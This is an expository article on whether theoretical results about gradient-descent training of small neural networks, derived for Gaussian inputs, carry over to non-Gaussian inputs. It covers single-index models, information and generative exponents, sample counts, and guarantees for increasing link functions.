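# Do results about neural network training with Gaussian inputs hold when the inputs are not Gaussian?

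## What is the Gaussian-input assumption, and why do theorists make it?

Gradient descent trains a neural network by measuring its error on some examples, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this many times. Nobody has a full mathematical account of this process for large networks on real data, but for small networks with a single layer of hidden units, theorists can often predict the whole course of training, including how many examples it takes. Most of these predictions assume Gaussian inputs, meaning that each input is a list of d numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. Photographs and sentences don't fit this description (neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for example, tend to have similar values), so it matters which predictions would still hold without the assumption.

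### The standard setup

A two-layer network takes an input x with d coordinates and computes

f(x) = v₁ g(w₁·x) + v₂ g(w₂·x) + … + v_K g(w_K·x).

Hidden unit k has its own weight vector wₖ. It computes the weighted sum wₖ·x and applies a fixed activation function g to the result. The network's output is the sum of the units' values, weighted by vₖ. A common choice is g(z) = max(z, 0), so that a unit contributes nothing unless its weighted sum is positive.

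Training also needs a label for each input. In the teacher-student setup, the theorist draws random inputs, labels them with a network whose weights are fixed, called the teacher, and trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the labels. This is artificial, but because the theorist knows the teacher's weights, they can measure exactly how close the student is to the teacher. Zdeborová and Krzakala's review *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) traces the setup to work on the perceptron, a classifier with one unit.

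A teacher with one hidden unit gives the single-index model, y = g(θ*·x), where θ* is an unknown unit vector and g is the link function. With g(z) = z² this is phase retrieval, where the label gives the size of the projection θ*·x but not its sign. The student has the same form, g(θ·x), and training must align θ with θ*. The overlap m = θ·θ*, the cosine of the angle between the two directions, measures progress and equals 1 when they match. At a random start it is about 1/√d in size, or 0.01 for d = 10,000, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular.

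The training rule is online SGD. At each step the computer draws a fresh example, moves θ a small distance δ against the gradient of the squared error on that one example, and rescales θ to length one:

θ ← (θ − δ∇ℓ) / |θ − δ∇ℓ|, with ℓ = (g(θ·x) − y)².

Each example is used only once, so the number of steps equals the number of samples. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, point out that this is close to current practice for large language models, which see most of their training text only once or twice. It describes image classification less well, because training there reuses the examples.

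### From d dimensions to one number

The Gaussian-input assumption is that each input x is drawn from N(0, I_d). In *On Single Index Models Beyond Gaussian Data*, Bruna, Pillaud-Vivien and Zweig (2023) identify two properties of this distribution as the basis of the theory. The first is rotational symmetry. The probability density at x depends only on the length of x, so rotating the inputs does not change their distribution. The second is stability under projection, which means that for every unit vector θ, θ·x is a standard Gaussian, and any two such projections are jointly Gaussian.

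Together they collapse the problem. Average the squared error over all inputs to get the population loss,

L(θ) = E[(g(θ·x) − g(θ*·x))²].

The input enters only through the two numbers θ·x and θ*·x. These are standard Gaussians with correlation m, and there is only one joint Gaussian distribution with that description. So L is a function of m alone, say L(θ) = ℓ(m), however large d is. (Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, do this by writing θ·x as mz + √(1 − m²)w, where z = θ*·x and w is an independent Gaussian.) The gradient of ℓ(m) along the sphere is ℓ′(m)(θ* − mθ). Moving θ against it and taking the inner product with θ* gives

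dm/dt = −ℓ′(m)(1 − m²).

In phase retrieval, a standard Gaussian has fourth moment 3 and the average of (θ·x)²(θ*·x)² is 1 + 2m², so the loss is ℓ(m) = 3 + 3 − 2(1 + 2m²) = 4(1 − m²) and dm/dt = 8m(1 − m²). About 60 per cent of the time taken to go from m = 0.01 to m = 0.95 is spent reaching 0.3.

Online SGD follows the gradient on one example at a time, which is a noisy version of the drift above. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, split each step into this drift and a random error with mean zero. The errors add up like a random walk, and a small enough step size keeps their sum below m's starting value of 1/√d. The paper also divides the run into a slow search phase and a fast descent towards m = 1. The search ends at weak recovery, when m reaches a constant that does not shrink with d,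 and its length depends on the link function through a single integer, the information exponent.

The error of a wider network depends on more than one overlap, but still on only a few. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, ran experiments with 784 inputs and a teacher with four units. A student with four units has 3,136 first-layer weights, but its error depends on them only through 16 student-teacher overlaps and 10 inner products among the student's own weight vectors.

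Rotational symmetry alone makes the loss a function of m alone, because any pair of directions can be rotated onto any other pair at the same angle. Stability under projection makes that function the same for every d and easy to calculate. Theorists also have to restrict either the link, for example to increasing functions, or the inputs. Bruna and colleagues cite proofs that, for certain combinations of inputs and link functions, no efficient method in a broad class can learn a single-index model. Assuming Gaussian inputs leaves the link almost unrestricted.

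### Inputs that are not Gaussian

An input distribution is isotropic if it has mean zero and identity covariance, so its variance is the same in every direction. It is a product distribution if its coordinates are independent, as with d fair coin flips each worth +1 or −1. It is rotationally symmetric if rotating it leaves it unchanged, as with a point drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √d. The Gaussian is the only isotropic distribution that is both a product distribution and rotationally symmetric.

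Phase retrieval can fail when the input coordinates are coin flips, each +1 or −1. If θ* = (1, 0, …, 0), the label is the square of the first coordinate, which is always 1, so there is nothing to learn. If θ* = (1, 1, …, 1)/√d, the label varies from input to input. With Gaussian inputs, these two problems are the same up to a rotation.

Cumulants put a size on the difference. The cumulants κ1, κ2, κ3, … of a random number X are the coefficients in

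log E[e^{tX}] = κ1 t + κ2 t²/2! + κ3 t³/3! + κ4 t⁴/4! + …

The first two cumulants are the mean and the variance. All higher cumulants of a Gaussian are zero, so the skewness κ3 and the excess kurtosis κ4 are the first that can distinguish a distribution from a Gaussian. If X has mean zero and variance one, κ3 = E[X³] and κ4 = E[X⁴] − 3; for a fair coin with values ±1, κ4 = −2. Cumulants of independent variables add, and rescaling X by a factor c multiplies the n-th cumulant by cⁿ. The projection of d independent coin flips onto (1, …, 1)/√d therefore has excess kurtosis −2/d, which is −0.02 at d = 100. This is an example of the central limit theorem, which says that a sum of many small independent contributions is nearly Gaussian whatever their individual distributions.

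The phase-retrieval loss can be recomputed in the same way for any isotropic product distribution whose coordinates all have excess kurtosis κ4. Write aᵢ for the coordinates of θ and bᵢ for those of θ*. Then

L(θ) = 4(1 − m²) + κ4 Σᵢ (aᵢ² − bᵢ²)².

The first term is the value for Gaussian inputs. If both vectors are delocalized, meaning that all their entries have size about 1/√d, the second term is of order 1/d and vanishes in high dimension. If the vectors point along coordinate axes, the second term is as large as the first, and when the inputs are coin flips it can cancel the first completely.

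Projections can look Gaussian even without independence. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1984 that if the data vectors have nearly equal lengths and are nearly orthogonal, most one-dimensional projections are close to Gaussian. Meckes's *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) restates their theorem. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) explains that when the lengths vary, most projections look like a scale mixture, a blend of wide and narrow Gaussians. Images that differ a lot in contrast would behave this way, since a high-contrast image is a long vector.

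This argument covers most directions, but not all. A randomly initialised θ is a typical direction, so the student's projection of the input initially looks Gaussian. But θ* may not be typical, and training moves θ towards it. Data analysts have long searched for the projections that look least Gaussian, because typical ones show little structure.

### From physics to theorems

Following a few overlaps instead of all the weights is an idea from statistical physics, which describes a gas by its temperature and pressure rather than its individual molecules. Biehl and Schwarze (1995), in *Learning by on-line gradient descent*, derived deterministic differential equations for the overlaps in networks that learn from random inputs. Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, derived them for two-layer students with any number of hidden units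 and output weights fixed at one. They used the activation g(z) = erf(z/√2). With one student unit and one teacher unit, both of length one, their formula for the generalisation error reduces to 1/3 − (2/π) arcsin(m/2), which is zero at m = 1. With three units in each network, their equations produce a long plateau in which every student unit resembles all the teacher units equally and the error stays near 0.02. The plateau ends when tiny initial differences grow and each student unit settles on one teacher unit.

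Saad and Solla assumed only that the input components were uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, not that they were Gaussian. They then took Gaussian averages over the hidden units' weighted sums. Coolen and Saad's *Dynamics of Supervised Learning with Restricted Training Sets* uses vectors of ±1 as inputs and lists what the method needs: a teacher, an input dimension that tends to infinity so that the central limit theorem applies, finitely many hidden units, and fresh examples at every step. The last condition is essential. When Coolen and Saad simulated a student with input dimension 10,000 that kept revisiting the same 5,000 examples, its weights became correlated with those examples, and its weighted sums on them were visibly non-Gaussian.

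Gaussian inputs became an explicit assumption when researchers began to prove these results. Goldt and colleagues assumed x ~ N(0, I_d) and proved that the physicists' equations are exact in the limit of large d, with an error of at most a constant over √d during a number of steps proportional to d. The assumption simplifies the proof because projections of Gaussian inputs are exactly Gaussian at every d, which leaves no central-limit error to control. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, built a general theory of these limits that includes step sizes large enough to add a correction to the equations. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent*, returned to the physicists' original position by proving that a broad family of such equations also holds for product distributions,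 provided that the initial weights and the teacher are delocalized. Gaussian inputs are still the default for new problems. For example, Zhou and colleagues use them throughout their work on networks whose width grows in proportion to d.

### What it means for a result to survive

"The Gaussian result still holds" can mean four different things, and a change of inputs may preserve one of them and destroy another.

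1. The limiting trajectory is the curve that m, or a larger set of overlaps, follows as d grows and the number of steps grows in proportion to it. This is what Gheissari and Jagannath proved for product distributions. They also proved that the random fluctuations around the curve's resting points do, in general, depend on the input distribution.

2. The number of samples needed means how many examples it takes to reach weak recovery, usually as a power of d. It does not follow from the trajectory. In phase retrieval the starting overlap 1/√d tends to zero, and the equation dm/dt = 8m(1 − m²) started at exactly zero stays there forever. The limiting trajectory is then a flat line, while the actual run escapes after about d log d samples. Two input distributions could share the flat line and differ in the time to escape.

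3. Which targets are learnable is a cruder matter: whether the student ever finds θ* with a reasonable amount of data. The coin-flip example with θ* = (1, 0, …, 0) fails here, for any algorithm. The change can also go the other way, if the inputs give away something about θ* that Gaussian inputs would hide.

4. The final test error is the average error on fresh inputs once training has finished. Much of the work on it concerns networks that minimise the error on a fixed training set, and for these the path of training plays no part. Gheissari and Jagannath describe a conjecture, the Deep Gaussian Equivalence Conjecture, that has one version for weights during online SGD and a separate one for such minimisers. The final error can also agree when nothing else does. In a single-index problem without label noise, a student that reaches m = 1 has zero test error whatever the inputs were, even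 if it needed a hundred times more of them.

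## What does the theory predict when inputs are Gaussian?

With Gaussian inputs, the loss in phase retrieval is 4(1 − m²). A similar formula holds for every link function, and the shape of the loss near m = 0 determines how many samples online SGD needs.

### The loss as a power series in the overlap

The formula comes from expanding the link in Hermite polynomials. The first few are He_0(z) = 1, He_1(z) = z, He_2(z) = z² − 1, He_3(z) = z³ − 3z and He_4(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. If z is a standard Gaussian, the average of He_j(z)He_k(z) is zero when j ≠ k and k! when j = k. Dividing He_k by √(k!) therefore gives a polynomial h_k whose average square is 1. Any link g with a finite average square is a sum

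g(z) = c₀ + c₁h₁(z) + c₂h₂(z) + …, with c_k = E[g(z)h_k(z)].

Write u = θ·x for the student's projection of the input and v = θ*·x for the teacher's. These are standard Gaussians with correlation m. The Hermite polynomials satisfy

e^(tu − t²/2) = Σ_k He_k(u) t^k/k!

for every number t. Multiply this by the same expression for v, with another number r in place of t, and take the average. Because u and v are jointly Gaussian, the left-hand side becomes e^(trm). Comparing the coefficients of t^j r^k on the two sides gives

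E[h_j(u)h_k(v)] = m^k if j = k, and 0 otherwise.

So terms of different degree do not interact, and the loss is

L = E[g(u)²] + E[g(v)²] − 2E[g(u)g(v)] = 2 Σ_k c_k² (1 − m^k).

For phase retrieval, z² = 1 + √2 h₂(z), so c₂² = 2 and the formula again gives 4(1 − m²). For g(z) = z³ = 3He₁(z) + He₃(z), it gives 18(1 − m) + 12(1 − m³). Every term in both expressions decreases as m rises from 0 to 1, so gradient descent on the population loss reaches m = 1 from any start with m > 0.

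That conclusion depends on the student having the teacher's link. If the student has a different link, the product of the two links' coefficients replaces c_k², and this product can be zero or negative. Ben Arous and colleagues show that the loss is completely flat when a student with the link z is trained to fit a teacher with the link z² − 1, so training never finds θ*. They also give pairs of links for which the loss is a constant plus −m² + m⁴, which is smallest at m = 1/√2, so training stops there.

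### The information exponent

Substituting the series into dm/dt = −ℓ′(m)(1 − m²) gives

dm/dt = 2(1 − m²) Σ_k k c_k² m^(k−1).

At a random start, m is about 1/√d, so each extra degree makes a term smaller by a factor of about √d. The largest term is therefore the one with the lowest degree k ≥ 1 whose coefficient is non-zero. This degree is called the information exponent s, and near the start the pull towards θ* is of size m^(s−1).

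The links z, z³ and max(z, 0) have s = 1. The links z² and |z| have s = 2, because an even function has no odd-degree Hermite terms. Changing z³ to z³ − 3z removes the degree-one Hermite term and raises s from 1 to 3.

### How many samples online SGD needs

Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, give a short heuristic for the sample count. On one example, online SGD moves θ by ηv, where η is the step size and v is minus the gradient. The component of v along θ* averages about m^(s−1). But v is a multiple of the input, so its squared length is about d, and most of it points in useless directions. When the algorithm rescales θ to length one, this useless movement shrinks m by a fraction of about η²d/2. The average change in m is therefore

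ηm^(s−1) − η²dm/2.

The best step size is η = m^(s−2)/d, which increases the overlap m by m^(2s−3)/(2d) per example. Doubling the overlap from m to 2m then takes about 2d/m^(2s−4) examples, up to a constant.

For s = 3, doubling m takes 2d/m² examples, so each doubling takes a quarter as many as the one before. The first doubling, from m = 1/√d, takes about d² examples, more than all the later ones combined. For larger s, the number of examples per doubling falls even faster, and the total is about d^(s−1). For s = 2, every doubling takes about 2d examples and the run needs about ½ log₂ d doublings, so the total is of order d log d. For s = 1, the last doubling takes the most examples, and the total is about d.

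Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these counts are correct up to logarithmic factors. For s = 1, online SGD reaches m → 1 if the number of samples is much larger than d, and does not even reach weak recovery if the number is much smaller than d. The corresponding thresholds are d(log d)² and d log d for s = 2, and d^(s−1)(log d)² and d^(s−1) for s ≥ 3. The positive result assumes a start with m > 0, which half of all random starts satisfy. They also proved that once m reaches a constant, getting close to 1 takes only about d more samples, whatever the link.

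Here are the predictions for d = 1,000, where m typically starts at 0.032. The third column comes from solving dm/dt from that value to m = 0.95, with no noise and a fixed step size.

| Link | Size of the pull at the start, m^(s−1) | Share of the time spent below m = 0.5 | Samples, ignoring constants and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| He_1 | 1 | 29% | 1,000 |
| He_2 | 0.03 | 64% | 1,000 |
| He_3 | 0.001 | 93% | 1 million |
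| He_4 | 0.00003 | 99% | 1 billion |

Logarithms are not negligible at this size. Since log 1,000 is about 7, the entry for He_2 is closer to 7,000.

Ben Arous and colleagues ran the algorithm at d = 3,000. From random starts, they used 300,000 samples for the link z² and 90 million for He_3, and in both cases the algorithm needed nearly all of the samples to reach a visible overlap. The moment of escape varied a lot between runs. For either link, 1.5 million samples were enough when they started at m = 0.5, and these runs stayed close to the noiseless curve.

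For s ≥ 3, their lower bound of d^(s−1) holds only if the step size is small enough. If the step size can be as large as a constant over d, their argument only rules out success with fewer than about d^(s/2) samples. It also applies only to the version of SGD that rescales θ to length one. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, proved a lower bound of d^(s−1) for s ≥ 2, up to logarithms, for ordinary SGD without either restriction. Their bound covers neural networks of any architecture whose first layer is linear, as long as rare, very large gradients do not dominate the updates. At each step, SGD adds a multiple of one input to the weights. If those multiples were fixed numbers, the weights would follow a random walk with no preferred direction, and the overlap would stay near 1/√d. Barzilai and Shamir showed that real SGD,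 where the multiples depend on the data, stays close to this random walk for as long as the pull is weak.

### Smoothing the loss

Online SGD uses its samples inefficiently when s ≥ 3. Damian and colleagues (2023) reduced the count to d^(s/2) by running online SGD on a smoothed loss. At each step they replace the loss at θ by its average over the points

(θ + λz)/|θ + λz|,

where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to θ. The radius λ can be as large as d^(1/4), so this is not a small blur. At d = 1,000, λ is 5.6 and the points are 80 degrees away from θ.

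The case s = 4 shows why it helps. The overlap of one of these points with θ* is about (m + λζ)/λ, where ζ = z·θ* is random and about 1/√d in size. The original loss depends on m through m⁴. After smoothing, the average of (m + λζ)⁴ is

m⁴ + 6m²λ²/d + a constant.

The new m² term produces a pull proportional to m, as a link with s = 2 does, but with a small coefficient. Averaging over distant points also cancels noise. At the start, the pull weakens by a factor of about λ², but the noise weakens by a factor of about λ⁴.

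The benefit lasts until m reaches λ/√d, which is d^(−1/4) for the largest allowed λ. From there, ordinary online SGD needs about d/m^(2s−4) = d^(s/2) further samples, which is also about the total for the whole run. At d = 1,000, that is roughly 32,000 samples for He_3 and a million for He_4. Damian and colleagues ran simulations with s = 3, 4 and 5 and d between 256 and 8,192, fitted power laws to the number of samples, and found exponents close to s/2.

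They also showed that d^(s/2) is the best possible for correlational statistical query algorithms, which learn about the labels only through approximate averages of the form E[y·φ(x)], where the algorithm chooses φ. Gradient descent on the squared loss seems to belong to this class, since y appears in the gradient only as a multiplier. However, the lower bound allows adversarial errors in the averages, and converting it to a sample count requires assuming that n samples give errors of about 1/√n. The bound is therefore good evidence about the limits of SGD on fresh samples, but it does not prove them.

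Explicit smoothing is unnecessary. In *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging*, Wei, Damian and Lee (2026) ran Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise, on a fixed training set. When the noise is strong, θ moves over the whole sphere and its overlap with θ* stays near zero. But its average over time points towards θ* when s is odd, because the small pulls add up and the random movements cancel. When s is even, the pulls at θ and −θ cancel too, so the algorithm averages the matrix θθᵀ and takes its top eigenvector. About d^(s/2) samples are enough, with a final stage of online SGD when s is odd. The run is very long, however, since the bound on the averaging time grows at least as fast as d^s.

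### Transforming the labels

An algorithm can also transform the labels before it starts. With the link He_3, for example, the average of y(θ*·x) is zero, which is why s is not 1. But the average of y³(θ*·x) is E[(z³ − 3z)³z] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324. So after cubing the labels, the problem has information exponent 1, and the average of y³x over the samples points along θ*. The number of samples needed is proportional to d, but the constant is large, since the signal in this average matches the noise only at about 110d samples. A transformation that grows more slowly for large labels would do better than cubing.

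Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, define the generative exponent s* as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. Equivalently, s* is the lowest k ≥ 1 for which the average of h_k(θ*·x) among inputs with label y depends on y. It is never larger than s. For polynomial links, s* is 1 if the polynomial is not even and 2 if it is even and non-constant, so He_50 is about as easy to learn as z². s* can also be finite when s is infinite. For example, if y = ξ(θ*·x), where ξ is independent Gaussian noise, the average label is zero for every input, so s is infinite, but squaring the labels gives a noisy form of phase retrieval.

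For some links, no transformation of the label lowers the exponent. One example is z²e^(−z²), for which s and s* are both 4. Almost every label is compatible with two values of z², one below 1 and one above. Weighted by their probabilities given the label, these values average exactly 1, which is also the average of z² before seeing the label. Conditioning on the label therefore doesn't change the second moment of θ*·x, and the odd moments are zero by symmetry.

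Damian and colleagues (2024) proved that when s* ≥ 2, about d^(s*/2) samples are necessary for two broad families of algorithms: statistical query algorithms, which can obtain the approximate average of any function of x and y, and algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data. They also gave an algorithm that succeeds with that many samples. Extending the lower bound to all polynomial-time algorithms requires a conjecture, and there are known exceptions. Some methods based on lattice reduction need fewer samples for certain periodic links, but only when the labels contain no noise.

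### Using each example twice

Nobody transforms the labels by hand when training a neural network. But gradient descent can do it without being told to, if it uses the same example more than once. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with one hidden unit that has activation σ and starts at θ = 0. The first step on an example (x, y) moves θ to ησ′(0)yx. The unit's weighted sum on the same example is now

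θ·x = ησ′(0)|x|²y.

Since |x|² is about d and η is about 1/d, θ·x after the first step is a constant times y, say ay. The second step on the same example adds a multiple of yσ′(ay)x. The factor in front of x is now a non-linear function of the label, even though the loss is squared error. If the second step used a fresh example, θ·x would be unrelated to the new label.

Expanding σ′ produces powers of y. Lee and colleagues proved that for every polynomial link, some power of y lowers the information exponent to 1, or to 2 if the link is even. Their two-layer network learns any polynomial single-index model with about d samples, up to logarithms. For links with s* ≥ 3, it needs about d^(s*−1) samples. These results disproved a conjecture that gradient descent that reuses its data needs at least d^(s/2) samples. Their algorithm is not quite standard training, because it takes exactly two steps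 on each batch, keeps only a small part of the resulting change, and trains the two layers one after the other.

In a setup closer to practice, Lee and colleagues also trained 1,024 ReLU units on the target He_3(θ*·x). Gradient descent that reused one batch reached low test error with a number of samples roughly proportional to d, while online SGD did not achieve weak recovery even with about d² samples.

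In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined label transformations with a form of smoothing to train a two-layer network with about d^(s*/2) samples for every s* ≥ 2. This matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In their experiments with z²e^(−z²), which has s* = 4, the required number of samples grew roughly as d², as predicted.

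In the other paper, *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied whether using the whole training set at every step can remove the log d factor from the sample size needed for phase retrieval. No transformation of the labels can remove it, since an even link always has s* ≥ 2. Using the whole training set doesn't remove it either when the link is z² and the loss rewards correlation between predictions and labels. The largest of n labels is of order log n, and that one example can outweigh the signal from all the others unless n is at least of order d log d. If the link is a truncated version of z², no label can be that large, and about d samples are enough for weak recovery, while online SGD still needs d log d.

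At d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the predictions for the two improvements are:

| Link | s | Smoothed loss | s* | Smoothing and the best label transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He_1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| He_2 | 2 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| He_3 | 3 | 32,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| He_4 | 4 | 1 million | 2 | 1,000 |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | 1 million | 4 | 1 million |

### Targets with several directions

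A multi-index target depends on a few projections z₁, z₂, … of the input onto perpendicular unit vectors. The student now has to find several directions, and finding one can make the next much easier. Compare

z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃.

Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the overlaps of a hidden unit with the three directions. For Gaussian inputs, the average of the unit's output times z₁z₂z₃ is proportional to m₁m₂m₃. So if the target is z₁z₂z₃ alone, the pull towards the second direction is of size m₁m₃, which is about 1/d at the start. The pulls towards the other two directions are also about 1/d at the start. This is as weak as the pull for a single-index link with s = 3.

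The second target starts with the term z₁, whose pull on m₁ does not depend on any overlap, so online SGD finds the first direction with about d samples. The term z₁z₂ pulls m₂ with a strength proportional to m₁, which is now a constant, so the second direction also takes about d samples. The third direction follows in the same way. At d = 1,000, the theory predicts about 1,000 samples for this target and a million for z₁z₂z₃, even though this target has more terms.

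Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, call targets like the second one staircases and measure the difficulty by the leap complexity. To calculate it, we write the target as a sum of products of Hermite polynomials in the z's and add the products one at a time. For each product, we add up the degrees of the variables that have not appeared before. The largest of these sums is the leap for that order, and the leap complexity is the smallest leap over all orders. It is 1 for the staircase and 3 for z₁z₂z₃. For a single-index link it equals the information exponent. For He_2(z₁) + He_2(z₂) + He_2(z₃) + He_3(z₁)He_8(z₃) it is 2, because the last product contains no new variable, so its degrees are not counted.

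Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD on an ordinary fully connected network needs about d^(Leap−1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1. They prove this for two-layer networks and certain targets whose products build on one another, but with a modified algorithm that trains the layers separately and projects its gradient steps.

The conjecture excludes a negligible set of targets, and z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ shows why Gaussian inputs need such an exception. This target has leap 1. But a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussians, and in these variables the target is √2·a + (a² − b²)/2. The linear term contains only a, and b appears only as a square, so finding b is a problem with exponent 2. Abbe and colleagues suggest that, for Gaussian inputs, defining the leap so that it does not depend on the choice of axes would remove the exception.

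With several directions, the student can also find the right subspace but be misaligned within it, a problem that cannot arise with a single direction. Bruna and Hsu explain that this misalignment can create false optima. Learning the link function at the same time as the directions, but on a faster time scale, removes them.

### Where the derivation used Gaussian inputs

Rotational symmetry is enough to make both the original and the smoothed loss depend only on m. Ben Arous and colleagues' general theorem assumes that the loss depends only on m, that it decreases for m > 0, and that the gradient noise has bounded moments of the right size. They define the information exponent as the order of the first non-zero derivative of ℓ at m = 0, without reference to Hermite polynomials.

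The derivation relies on the projections being Gaussian when it replaces the average of the product of two exponentials with e^(trm). Because of this step, a degree-k term in the link becomes exactly an m^k term in the loss. Without it, the Hermite coefficients of the link may not give the right exponent. (For inputs that are only rotationally symmetric, spherical harmonics replace the Hermite polynomials.) The generative exponent and the Gaussian version of the leap rely on Hermite polynomials in the same way.

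Other steps used neither property. The starting overlap of 1/√d comes from choosing θ at random, not from the inputs. The squared gradient length of about d, and the constant a in the two-step argument, need only inputs whose length is close to √d. Barzilai and Shamir's general lower bound assumes light-tailed inputs of nearly constant length, which need not be Gaussian. Abbe and colleagues also define the leap for coin-flip inputs, using products of coordinates in place of Hermite polynomials. In a simulation with 100 coin flips and the target z₁ + z₁z₂⋯z₅ + z₁z₂⋯z₉ + z₁z₂⋯z₁₄, the test error of a two-layer network fell in separate drops with long plateaus between them, as the network learned one product after another.

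## Which guarantees never needed Gaussian inputs?

Another line of work, which Bruna and colleagues trace back to at least 2009, requires the link to be increasing, like ReLU or the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), but allows a wide range of input distributions.

### Why increasing links are easy

These algorithms don't rescale θ, so in this section it can have any length. Write a = θ·x for the student's weighted sum and b = θ*·x for the teacher's. The gradient of the loss is 2E[(g(a) − g(b)) g′(a) x], and its inner product with θ − θ* is

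2E[(g(a) − g(b)) g′(a) (a − b)].

If g is increasing, g(a) − g(b) has the same sign as a − b, and g′(a) is never negative. So the inner product can't be negative, whatever the distribution of x. This means that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, never increases the distance between θ and θ*.

Guaranteeing that θ reaches θ* requires the inner product to be strictly positive. The simplest case is a link whose slope is at least γ > 0 everywhere, such as the leaky ReLU, which has slope 1 for positive z and a smaller slope, say 0.1, for negative z. The inner product is then at least 2γ²λ|θ − θ*|², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ]. *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) uses this bound to prove that gradient descent on the population loss converges to θ* exponentially fast from any starting point. The proof requires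 only that the inputs have bounded moments and that λ > 0, meaning the inputs don't all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

Coin-flip inputs meet these conditions, so gradient descent with a leaky ReLU finds even θ* = (1, 0, …, 0), which was impossible in phase retrieval. This works because a strictly increasing link g is invertible. Without label noise, g⁻¹(y) equals θ*·x, so the problem can be rewritten as linear regression.

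### ReLU needs inputs that are spread out

ReLU is flat for negative z, so g′(a) = 0 on every input with a < 0, and the student learns nothing from those inputs. Yehudai and Shamir built a distribution on which this stops training. Each input is one of d points, and point i is zero except in coordinate i, where it is +1 or −1. The label for point i depends only on θ*ᵢ, and only point i can change θᵢ. If θᵢ starts with the opposite sign to point i's nonzero coordinate, the student's output and gradient on point i are both zero, so θᵢ never moves.

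When the initial weights are independent of one another, some choice of signs leaves at least a quarter of the coordinates stuck, with probability exponentially close to 1. The loss then never falls below a quarter of the loss of a student that always outputs zero. The same argument works for a smooth distribution concentrated near the d points.

The problem is easy because each label directly gives one coordinate of θ*. The GLMTron algorithm, which drops the factor g′(a) from the update, doesn't get stuck. It learns any increasing link with bounded slope from any inputs of bounded length, so the failure comes from the gradient.

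Yehudai and Shamir rule out such distributions by requiring the inputs to be spread out in every plane that contains θ*. When x is projected onto such a plane, its density must be at least β at every point within a distance α of the origin. Standard Gaussian inputs satisfy this for every d, for example with α = 1 and β = 0.09. Coin flips don't, because they project to isolated points.

On inputs where a and b are both positive, ReLU is the identity, and the term inside the average is (a − b)². These inputs form a wedge in the plane through θ and θ*, and the spread condition guarantees that enough inputs fall in it. The wedge shrinks to nothing as θ turns towards −θ*, so the proof must show that θ stays away from that direction. If |θ − θ*| < 1 at the start, the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, and it stays below 90 degrees because the distance never grows. If the starting θ is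 random and very short, |θ − θ*| < 1 holds almost exactly when θ·θ* > 0, which happens half the time.

Yehudai and Shamir prove convergence with probability close to 1/2 for any increasing link with positive slope just above zero. The result covers gradient flow, gradient descent and online SGD, as long as the slope is bounded and the inputs are spread out and bounded in length. If the link is ReLU and the inputs are also rotationally symmetric, they prove that gradient flow succeeds with probability exponentially close to 1, because the angle between θ and θ* never increases. This argument fails when the inputs have a non-zero mean. In a two-dimensional experiment with Gaussian inputs centred at (0, 1) and θ* = (1, 0), the angle first grew, although gradient descent still reached θ*.

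These guarantees are much less informative about speed than the Gaussian theory. For ReLU and Gaussian inputs, the best choice of α and β gives a convergence rate about 600 times slower than the true rate near θ*. The bound for online SGD is looser still. For isotropic inputs, whose squared length is about d, and the recommended initialisation, the number of steps in the theorem grows like d⁷, whereas the Gaussian theory gives about d.

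### Labels that no single unit can fit

Both results above assume that a teacher with the same link produced the labels. *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2020) allows any bounded labels. It compares the student's error with OPT, the smallest error that any single unit with weights of length at most 1 can achieve. Gradient descent starts at θ = 0 and uses the whole training set at every step.

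Let v be the weights of the best unit and θ the student's weights. While the student's error is much larger than OPT, the part of each step that moves θ towards v outweighs the effect of labels that v can't fit, so |θ − v|² falls by at least a fixed amount. This squared distance starts at 1 or less, so it can't keep falling by that amount, and the error must come within a constant factor of OPT. For strictly increasing links with bounded slope, the inputs only need to have bounded length. If the labels come from a teacher plus mean-zero noise, about 1/ε² samples are enough to bring the error within ε of OPT.

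The constant factor can be large, about 12,000 for a leaky ReLU with slopes 1 and 0.1. The sample count also has a hidden dependence on the length of the inputs. For the sigmoid, whose slope is tiny far from zero, Frei and colleagues note that the count can grow as e^B, where B is the largest input length. Isotropic inputs in d dimensions have B of at least √d, so at d = 1,000, e^B is at least about 5 × 10¹³.

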